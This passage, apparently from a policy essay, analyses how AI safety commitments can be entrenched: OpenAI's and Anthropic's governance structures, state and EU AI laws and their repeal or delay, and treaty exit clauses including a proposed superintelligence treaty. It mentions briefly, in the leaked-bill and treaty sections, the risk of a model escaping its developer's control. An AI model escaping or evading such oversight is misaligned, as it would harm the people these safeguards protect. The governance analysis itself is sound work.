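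The rule on safety decisions is stricter than the usual PBC duty because it forbids directors from weighing profit against the mission. Its weakness is that "safety" is open to interpretation. Directors who treat a launch date as a commercial matter can weigh profit as usual, and an outsider would struggle to prove that they had misclassified the decision.

The Safety and Security Committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, could already delay releases before the restructuring. Because the committee belongs to the foundation, the company's board can't abolish it. But when the restructuring took effect, every member of the foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI promised that within a year at least two foundation directors would not sit on the company's board. Even then, most of the foundation directors, who can replace the committee's members,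 could also sit on the board of the company the committee is supposed to restrain.

The attorneys general are the more independent check because they have no shares and gain nothing from a model's release. But voters elect both of them, and a successor may have other priorities. An office that mostly handles charities and fraud may also find it hard to judge whether the committee should have stopped a particular model.

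Private citizens can hardly take over that role. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued OpenAI over its turn towards profit. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the restructuring while the case continued. People who never donated to OpenAI would have an even weaker claim to enforce its charitable purpose.

In a tax return filed soon after the restructuring, the foundation gave a shorter version of its mission that left out the word "safely", which earlier returns had included. The safety undertakings do not depend on that word, but the change is a good reason to state a safety duty separately from a mission statement, which a charity may rewrite for many reasons.

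### Anthropic's trust

OpenAI had to bargain with the attorneys general because it had started as a charity. Anthropic has always been a business, so no official had the same power to demand conditions from it. It relies instead on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it created in 2023.

According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust has five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and its rules are designed to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. The trustees choose their own successors. In January 2026 the trust announced that it had appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court (Anthropic, 2026).

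The trust holds Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. The stock carries no claim on profits and no vote on most other matters. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, although the directors they elect could.

Choosing directors is an indirect way to protect a tripwire. The trustees cannot order a pause, and when the board dropped the company's commitment to pause, it only had to consult them. Their remedy, if they had objected, would have been to elect different directors afterwards. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust still looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The board has its own safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell,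 a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*

From the start, Anthropic regarded the trust as an experiment and let sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders change its powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. This was a reasonable worry while Amazon and Google were buying large stakes.

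### What the public offering changed

Anthropic began selling shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October, sets out five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9 per cent of the general vote |
| F | Founder LLC, a company formed by the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of the general vote |
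| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it |

The biggest change is the Class F share, which lets the founders decide most stockholder votes, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each continuing founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority of them directs the share. Four people can therefore control 50.1 per cent of the general vote, even if Anthropic issues more Class A shares.

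This largely removes the danger that an investor could buy enough votes to abolish the trust. Google and Amazon receive non-voting Class N shares, according to Mowshowitz, and a buyer who acquired every Class A share would still have only 49.9 per cent of the votes. Among stockholders, the trust now most needs protection from the founders.

Anthropic warned investors about much of this. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, the prospectus warns that the interests of the trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other stockholders, and that the structure could hinder an unwanted takeover or an attempt to vote out directors. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic may also delay or abandon profitable opportunities for its public purpose. These warnings make it harder for investors to claim later that the company misled them, which gives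 directors some protection if they put safety first.

Listing the shares also made it easier to sue over the directors' duty to balance profit and purpose. In a listed PBC, stockholders can sue if they hold 2 per cent of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At the offering price of $83, that is about 24,100 shares, out of the 1.127 billion sold in the offering, according to Anthropic (2026). A pension fund could easily afford that many, whether it thought the company was neglecting safety or neglecting profit.

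Anthropic's classes of stock do not protect it from its financial commitments. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the company has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the offering, so it could afford to hold back a model for a while. Directors who wanted to stop for several years would have to renegotiate with suppliers who have no duty to serve Anthropic's mission.

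The balance will shift again once most of the founders have left and the Class F share ends. Mowshowitz writes that the employees' Class E shares will expire with it. The Standard reports that the board will also divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so stockholders could not replace all the directors they elect in one year. The charter also provides for the loss of the trust's Class T stock. If that stock disappeared or passed to someone who didn't share the trust's aims, the directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public purpose, but trustees could no longer replace them for ignoring that purpose.

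### Who could remove the trust's powers

Suppose the trust's four directors refuse to release a profitable model, and other stockholders want to end the trust's right to elect them.

An ordinary charter amendment would fail. The board would have to propose it, and the trust chose four of the seven directors. Even if one of those four supported it, Delaware law would normally require the consent of the trust, as the Class T holder. Without that consent, the amendment would not pass even if Founder LLC and the Class A holders cast every general vote in favour.

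The stockholders would therefore need a special route that bypasses the trust's consent. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Class F gives the founders 50.1 per cent of the vote. They also hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some options and stock awards, according to Financial Express. The Tech Portal's valuation of about $1.1 trillion at $83 a share implies roughly 13 billion shares outstanding, so the founders' Class A shares are about 13 per cent of the total. If the founders could vote all of them, they would gain at least 6 points, bringing their vote to about 56 per cent.

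How much help the founders would need depends on the threshold. Longterm Wiki, a weak source because it is machine-written, lists 75 per cent of the voting power as one of two routes under an earlier version of the charter. That figure predates the offering and may no longer apply. If the same threshold applied to the general vote today, the founders would be about 19 points short and would need more than two-fifths of the votes held by everyone else.

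The new buyers could not supply that many. The 1.127 billion shares sold in the offering are less than a tenth of the total and carry perhaps 5 per cent of the general vote. Earlier investors and employees hold far more. Employees also have Class E shares, which Anthropic allots almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. On Mowshowitz's reading, employees are the founders' most likely partners, and their refusal to join the founders might be the trust's best defence.

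No coalition could reach a majority of the general vote without Founder LLC. The trust is therefore fairly safe as long as at least four founders support it, and much less safe if they turn against it.

### Whether owners should be able to overrule trustees

Five trustees who pick their own successors might quarrel, lose interest or choose poor directors, and without an override, stockholders could do nothing about it. The experience of Honduras suggests that people are tempted to break rules they have no lawful way to change. Many investors would also refuse to fund a company if they had no way to stop a few trustees from ruining it. A high threshold is meant to reserve the override for failures that almost everyone recognises.

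If trustees block a model worth billions, every stockholder loses money, including those with no view on whether the model is safe. Stockholders could therefore vote by 90 per cent to override the trustees because the decision was expensive, even if it was right. South Africa's two-thirds rule failed the Cape's Black voters in 1936 for a similar reason, as the people with votes did not share the interest that the rule protected. Trustees may also give way early because they fear an override.

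Anthropic's founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times, and employees get most of their Class E votes by making similar pledges. The pledges reduce what they would personally gain from overruling the trust, but people who have promised shares to charity still want those shares to be valuable. The founders also believe in their own strategy, and the trust is supposed to check their judgement.

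### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI ran into this problem under its earlier structure in November 2023, when its nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors had no duty to increase profits, and investors could not vote them out. But Altman returned within five days, after pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff who held valuable equity, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Two of the directors who had dismissed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board.

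Supporters of an override can point to how badly the board handled Altman's dismissal. It accused him of not being consistently candid but gave no details, and nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. If the directors had destroyed the company for a poor reason, nobody would have had a lawful way to stop them.

But nobody had yet established whether the reason was poor. The law firm WilmerHale finished its review only in March 2024, long after most of the old board had gone. It found that the directors acted within their discretion, that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, and that concerns about product safety did not prompt the decision. Investors and staff reversed the dismissal before they could know any of this, and they would probably have pushed just as hard if the board had acted on a real danger. Employees' freedom to leave usually protects people from those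 in charge, but here it defeated the board's check on the chief executive.

The lack of a formal override did not save OpenAI's board, and having one would not have helped, since a large supermajority of investors and staff would have backed Altman within days. A rule that kept the decision to remove Altman in force for some weeks while the directors explained it to an independent reviewer might have helped, but only if staff had been willing to wait.

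Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients at the time that the same thing could not happen there. That is hard to accept under the present structure, because the trust's four directors could vote to dismiss Dario Amodei, and the founders, with enough employee support, could then strip the trust of its powers. They would be following the company's rules, and Amodei could vote on his own dismissal unless those rules barred him.

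A narrower override would deal with most of the legitimate complaints about bad trustees. It could let stockholders replace individual trustees by a large majority, but not reduce the trust's powers. Someone who holds no shares would nominate the successors, who should have no say over the decision that led to the vote until a fixed period has passed. Otherwise, stockholders could remove a safeguard by choosing trustees who would agree not to use it.

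## AI safety laws that a later legislature can undo

A legislature can repeal an AI safety law, usually by the same simple majority that passed it. An AI company can rewrite its safety policy and its shareholders can amend its charter, but neither can repeal a statute. Between 2024 and 2026, Colorado replaced its main AI law before it took effect, the EU postponed a large part of its AI Act, and federal politicians repeatedly tried to override state AI laws.

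### Why one legislature cannot bind the next

William Blackstone's eighteenth-century *Commentaries* set out the traditional English rule that an Act of Parliament cannot limit the power of later parliaments. American courts apply much the same rule to Congress and the state legislatures. The usual reason is that each legislature gets its authority from the voters who elected it, so it should not restrict legislatures elected later. If an ordinary AI statute required a two-thirds vote for its own repeal, a later legislature could normally still repeal it by simple majority.

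In *Legislative Entrenchment: A Reappraisal* (2002), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule challenged the rule that a legislature cannot bind its successors. They argued that the US Constitution contains no such rule and that legislatures already bind their successors in other ways, such as by borrowing money that later taxpayers must repay, signing long contracts or giving away public land. They saw no good reason to allow all this but forbid entrenched statutes.

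A later legislature can usually escape a contract, but not an entrenched statute, by paying compensation. John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport, in *Symmetric Entrenchment* (2003), also objected that a bare majority could entrench its own partisan laws. They would allow entrenchment only by a supermajority as large as the one needed for repeal. Their worry applies to AI because politicians who oppose regulation could use the same power to entrench a ban on safety rules.

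A legislature can partly bind its successors by giving people property or contract rights. In 1795 Georgia's legislators, many of whom had taken bribes, sold about 35 million acres cheaply to speculators, and their successors cancelled the sale a year later. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), the US Supreme Court agreed that one legislature can repeal another's laws, but held that Georgia could not take back land from people who had since bought it in good faith. A safety law rarely gives anyone such a right. Unless voters put it in a constitution or pass it as a protected ballot measure, its survival depends on how much trouble repeal would cause.

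### Colorado: repealed before it took effect

In May 2024 Colorado passed SB 24-205, the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. It covered AI that was a substantial factor in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. Governor Jared Polis signed it but immediately asked the legislature to revise it, according to Mondaq.

Colorado's AI law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, and the 20 months allowed for businesses to prepare also gave opponents time to attack it. In 2025 the legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026. President Trump then criticised it by name in an executive order, and Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department challenged it in court. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026.

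A working group had already drafted a replacement. The bill reached the Senate on 1 May and passed both houses by 9 May, by 34 votes to 1 and 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May. Its effect on the main duties was as follows:

| Duty in the 2024 law | Replacement, from January 2027 |
|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI | Dropped, though general discrimination law still applies |
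| Assess impacts, review systems yearly and run a risk-management programme | Dropped |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Dropped |
| Give businesses documentation about the software they use | Kept |
| Tell people that software will influence a decision | Kept |
| Explain decisions that go against them | Kept, with a 30-day deadline |
| Let them correct data and ask for human review | Kept, but review only where "commercially reasonable" |

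The replacement is stronger in some respects. It has no exemption for small businesses, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026). It also voids contracts in which a developer or its customer shifts liability for its own discrimination to the other. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a human reviewer must be trained, consider the underlying evidence and not simply default to the software's output. Critics of California's rules on automated decisions had asked for something similar.

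On balance, though, the new law protects people less. It mostly helps them after a decision has gone against them, whereas the duties it dropped would have made businesses look for problems beforehand. A rejected job applicant can ask for a review of their own rejection but can't see whether the software rejects thousands of similar people. Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing And Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* suggests that businesses may keep the old safeguards anyway to defend themselves against discrimination claims. Large companies might, but the state can no longer require any business to do so.

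Enforcement also looks weak. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 a business usually gets 60 days to fix a violation first. The legislature set aside $46,190 for enforcement, assuming the work would take less than half of one extra employee's time.

A supermajority requirement would not have saved the 2024 law, because nearly every legislator voted to replace it. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News that the first was "pretty aggressive" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). A duty to justify each reduction might have helped more, because legislators would have had to explain why complaints about compliance costs justified dropping every preventive duty instead of, for example, widening the 2024 law's exemption for small businesses.

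### The EU's delay

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its duties start in stages. One of the largest groups covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or assesses borrowers. Developers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

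The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, moved the start dates for high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It also added bans, starting in December 2026, on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the package took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun.

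Officials say the rules were delayed because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were not ready. Critics call the delay a rollback under pressure from large technology companies and the United States. According to Mondaq, the Commission's proposal also reduced documentation, gave more companies the lighter rules meant for small firms, and shifted responsibility for teaching staff about AI from companies to public authorities. Late standards justify most of the delay, but they do not explain permanently reducing companies' duties, so the critics are right about at least some of the other changes.

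No general standstill obligation binds the EU's own legislature. The rule in *Repubblika* restricts member states and concerns the rule of law. Because the EU acted before its deadline, if a court applied the Belgian test to the omnibus, it would have to decide whether a duty already in law counts as existing protection before its start date, which the Brussels ruling left open.

If the court decided that such a duty counts, it would probably find a 16-month delay significant but justified, provided officials could show that companies could not comply without the standards. The permanent reductions would need separate reasons. The new bans could hardly make up for those reductions, since the bans do not help people whom hiring software rejects.

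The safety duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models had begun in August 2025, and the omnibus did not postpone them. The delay therefore affected rules that protect individuals against automated decisions much more than rules meant to prevent catastrophes.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. They must also publish safety information before releasing a new model. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who disclose serious dangers, and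 the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

If a large developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change, and the developer can publish the new version after it takes effect. The law makes a promise enforceable while it remains in the framework, but doesn't prevent the developer from removing that promise.

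A company can also keep its more demanding promises out of the framework. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode criticised Anthropic for writing a separate "frontier compliance framework" that was weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy and had no binding rules on the company's internal use of models. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei defended this as necessary for flexibility. The state can then enforce only a minimum that the company has largely chosen for itself, though companies understandably don't want to be fined for missing an ambitious goal.

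New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition, the part of the law most like a tripwire, before it could apply. In 2026, the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, another safety bill for the most advanced models. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), lawyers at DLA Piper thought a federal proposal from June 2026 drew on the approaches of all three states.

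### Federal floors and ceilings

Congress can override state law, which is called preemption. A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed, as the federal minimum wage does. A ceiling stops states from going further. Since 1978, for example, federal law has barred states from regulating air fares. A federal floor for AI safety would work like a non-regression clause for the whole country, while a ceiling could remove several states' protections at once.

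The first serious attempt to preempt state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium, which the Senate struck from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. An attempt to add preemption to that year's defence bill also failed. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds.

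In Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. That seems right, since an executive order is not an act of Congress. But the administration could still put pressure on states. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a safety bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

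In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required large developers to undergo independent audits every six months and frozen state laws on AI development. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the audits, the freeze and the draft's transparency duties would all have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. The expiry date would have limited the harm from a bad freeze, but it would also have let opponents end the safety duties by blocking renewal.

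Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are central to the state safety laws. On 19 November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum instead, so that more protective state laws would survive. She had not released the full text when Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) appeared ten days later.

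A floor requires someone to decide which laws are more protective. Suppose federal law gives large developers three days to report an incident, while a state gives them one day but covers fewer kinds of incident. A court could compare deadlines and coverage separately, and keep the one-day deadline for incidents that both laws cover. If it had to rate each law as a whole, it might discard the one-day deadline because the state law covers fewer kinds of incident.

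Companies have a fair complaint about inconsistent rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, cites laws that require websites to verify users' ages but restrict the data they could use to do it. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Butler responds that Congress should match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts. This would give companies more consistency without lowering standards, although states would still need room to respond to new dangers. Fiefia objected to a three-year freeze for that reason, calling three years "a lifetime in AI".

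The November elections improved the prospects for a floor. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan may advance her version without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. But Trump could veto it, and Democrats alone are well short of the two-thirds needed in each house to override him. By early December Congress had enacted neither a floor nor a ceiling, and the September White House accord was voluntary.

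### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. The draft would also preempt some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

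*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that critics compared the leaked bill unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act. The journalist Shakeel Hashim wrote that the bill would make it much harder to block models and set no standards or licensing for evaluators. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

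The draft included a power to stop dangerous models, which neither SB 53 nor the final RAISE Act gives a regulator. Mowshowitz considered the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. But he doubted that passing it would be better than passing nothing, because it would displace so much state law.

The imminent-risk requirement seems to be the worst flaw in Anthropic's draft. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon may be dangerous for months before anyone can point to a particular attack. Under an if-then commitment, the developer must have safeguards ready before it proceeds. The draft would instead let the developer proceed until the government proved its case, even though the developer would hold most of the evidence.

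Four days after the leak, Stanciuc reported that Anthropic had told lawmakers its preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Amodei later accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. He also pointed out that Anthropic had supported SB 53 and argued for a stronger version. Anthropic's record shows that a company can help pass a safety law and later propose a federal law that would weaken it.

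### What makes repeal harder

Similar laws in several states seem to have been the best protection so far, because opponents must win in each state capital or persuade Congress to override all the laws together. At a discussion in May 2026, Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, said that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). State legislators also defend their power to make such laws, and in June 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against the proposed three-year freeze. But a growing number of different laws strengthens the industry's case for a single federal rule.

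The money companies have already spent on compliance can also help protect a law. Once a company has hired staff and built systems to comply, it gains less from repeal and may want its competitors to bear the same costs. This works only if the law takes effect. California gave developers about three months between the signing of SB 53 and its enforcement, while Colorado gave businesses 20 months and then postponed the date. SB 53 also required less than Colorado's law and largely resembled what leading AI companies already did, so the early start does not fully explain its survival. Delays may also weaken later laws. Companies that prepared for the EU's original deadline spent money earlier than they needed to, and they may wait longer next time.

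Private lawsuits protect a law's enforcement more than they protect the law from being changed. If only an attorney general can sue, a new one can make the law almost meaningless by not enforcing it. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 avoids this by letting people sue companies that collect their fingerprints or face scans without consent. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one case. In 2024, after years of business complaints, the legislature sharply limited the damages but kept the right to sue. The lawsuits gave companies a stronger reason to oppose the law, but they also meant that its enforcement didn't depend on any one official.

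Public reporting is the weakest of these protections on its own. Colorado's legislators debated and passed their replacement in public, and hardly any voted against it. Publicity can help when the public learns of a proposal early. Critics of Anthropic's bill could read the draft and object before anyone introduced it. SB 53 allows companies to explain a weaker framework after it has taken effect. The law would help more if it required companies to publish the change and their reasons 30 days in advance, when employees, customers and state officials could still press them to drop it.

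## Treaty withdrawal: when the right to leave can remove a safeguard

A treaty can protect an AI safety rule from repeal by a single legislature, because no country can amend the treaty alone. But arms control treaties usually let a country leave, after which the rule no longer binds it. Exit rights therefore conflict with tripwires here. A tripwire in a treaty protects people everywhere, but the right to leave lets one government switch it off within its own borders without anyone's consent.

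### The exit clause in the nuclear treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-armed states and requires all other members to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under Article X, a member may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must give three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council, and state what the events were.

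A member judges for itself whether events are serious enough to justify withdrawal. The notice period gives other governments time to persuade it to stay or to prepare for its departure, but they cannot block the withdrawal.

### North Korea's notices of 1993 and 2003

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but had no inspection agreement in force until 1992. The inspections then worked as a tripwire should, finding signs that the country had produced more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea responded on 12 March by giving notice of withdrawal, citing American military exercises with South Korea and the agency's alleged bias.

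The withdrawal was due to take effect on 12 June. In May the Security Council called on North Korea to reconsider. On 11 June, after talks with the United States, North Korea announced that it was suspending its withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

That deal broke down in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, and on 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. It argued that it had used up all but one day of its notice period in 1993.

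The argument is weak. Article X doesn't provide for suspending a notice. If a member could suspend one and revive it ten years later, it could then leave overnight at any time, and the other members would lose the warning that the article requires. North Korea also cited new events in 2003, which suggests that it owed a new notice. In that case it could not have left before 10 April.

The other members never settled whether North Korea was still a party to the treaty. At their next meeting, the chair kept the country's nameplate himself so that nobody had to decide whether to display it. The IAEA referred the matter to the Security Council, which passed no resolution on the withdrawal at the time. In October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test, the Council imposed sanctions for its nuclear programme and demanded that it return to the treaty, which it has not done.

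The notice period was useful in 1993, when it set a deadline for talks. A longer one would probably have changed little in 2003, since the inspectors had already gone and the Council was unwilling to act. In 2009 the Council left the right to withdraw unchanged but affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. It also encouraged countries that export nuclear equipment to reserve the right to demand its return if the buyer withdraws.

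### Why governments want to keep the right

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked Iran again in 2026. In March 2026 Iranian legislators introduced a fast-tracked bill to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Ebrahim Rezaei, spokesman for parliament's national security committee, complained that membership had not protected Iran from attacks by nuclear powers, according to Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*. He added that Iran still had no intention of pursuing nuclear weapons.

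The campaign continued in September, when lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill to the parliament's Presiding Board, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). In November, a senior legislator called withdrawal a "serious national demand", according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026).

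Business Today's *Iran moves to fast track exit from Nuclear Non Proliferation Treaty* points out that leaving would free Iran from routine IAEA inspections. Other governments would then find it much harder to check Rezaei's assurance. But attacks on nuclear sites plausibly count as the "extraordinary events" that Article X requires for withdrawal. A member that could never leave would also have less influence over an agency it thought had failed it, which is Hirschman's point about exit and voice. Article X gives the same right to a government with a real grievance and to one that wants to avoid inspections.

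### Leaving without the chips

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty with much stricter exit terms. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believe that artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would halt progress towards it until the danger has passed, perhaps for decades. They concede that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt the treaty.

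The draft's main tripwire is the amount of computing used to train a model. Parties would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

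An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would have to agree unanimously to amend the treaty. Neither country could weaken it alone, but either could leave alone. Article XV of the draft sets these terms for leaving:

- The agreement has no expiry date.
- A party may withdraw on the same grounds as under the NPT, but must give 12 months' notice.
- During those months it must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI systems after it leaves. It must hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, or make them permanently inoperable.
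- After leaving, it still faces "protective actions" if credible evidence shows that it is trying to build superintelligence.

Protective actions range from hacking and the seizure of chips to military strikes on AI facilities, which the draft treats as a last resort.

Scher and colleagues fear that if one country left to race towards superintelligence, others would follow. They also note that sanctions did not stop North Korea. A year's notice leaves time to remove the equipment, and once it is gone, the remaining parties have less reason to attack the departing country. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the removal duties they propose also go beyond the precedents they found.

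The terms are weakest against a state that refuses to cooperate. Article XV doesn't make withdrawal conditional on certification, so a state could keep its chips, breach the agreement for a year and then no longer be bound by it. The other parties would have to accept this or consider force. The council must also approve surprise inspections unanimously, so the United States or China could apparently veto an inspection of itself.

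*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the draft published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids that veto because its 15-member council can order inspections by majority. Its drafters say they are not well versed in international law and offer the text as an illustration.

Scher and colleagues also mention stronger methods that they left out of their draft. The United States and China could install switches in each other's chip clusters that would shut them off permanently. Chips could require regular licences from several countries, or governments could put key facilities in third countries that could confiscate them. These methods take away a government's power to act before it is tempted to use it. But a government could also use such a switch to cripple its rival's civilian AI in an unrelated dispute.

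### Whether strict terms would keep states out

A government may hesitate to join an agreement if leaving means surrendering its most valuable computers. The proposal partly addresses this concern by making it no better to stay out. Under the version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, only parties may own AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence, and non-parties face the same protective actions. Scher and colleagues would also offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

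These incentives might persuade a small country that imports its chips, but they would do little to persuade the United States or China, because the pressure on everyone else depends on those two having joined. Strict exit terms would still appeal to both, because they would protect each country against the other's sudden departure.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a report series on AI chips, offer a simple model of when a great power would keep such an agreement. They assign a value of 1 to continued cooperation and 0 to both losing the race and a catastrophe. Let *W* be the value of winning, *d* the chance that an unrestricted race ends in catastrophe, and *p* the chance that the first country to break away wins if there is no catastrophe. Breaking away is then worth *W* × (1 − *d*) × *p*, and cooperation is stable if this value is below 1.

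With the model's example values of *W* = 1.5 and *d* = 0.1, breaking away is worthwhile only if the country has at least a 74 per cent chance of winning. The model concerns secret violations, but it helps explain the purpose of the withdrawal terms. If a country that left overnight with its chips had an 80 per cent chance of winning, leaving would be worth 1.08, slightly more than staying. If a year's notice and the loss of its equipment cut that chance to 50 per cent, leaving would be worth only 0.68.

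The same calculation applies to joining, so a country that is confident of winning may refuse to sign, whatever the exit terms are. The result also depends heavily on how much governments value victory. If winning is worth twice as much as cooperation, a 56 per cent chance is enough to justify breaking away. As Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, the model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than extinction. Most governments would probably prefer defeat to extinction, which makes racing more tempting than it is in the model.

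### Force against states outside the treaty

A treaty normally binds only the states that accept it. The parties to the draft treaty could promise not to treat one another's strikes as aggression, but they could not give up the rights of a country that had never joined.

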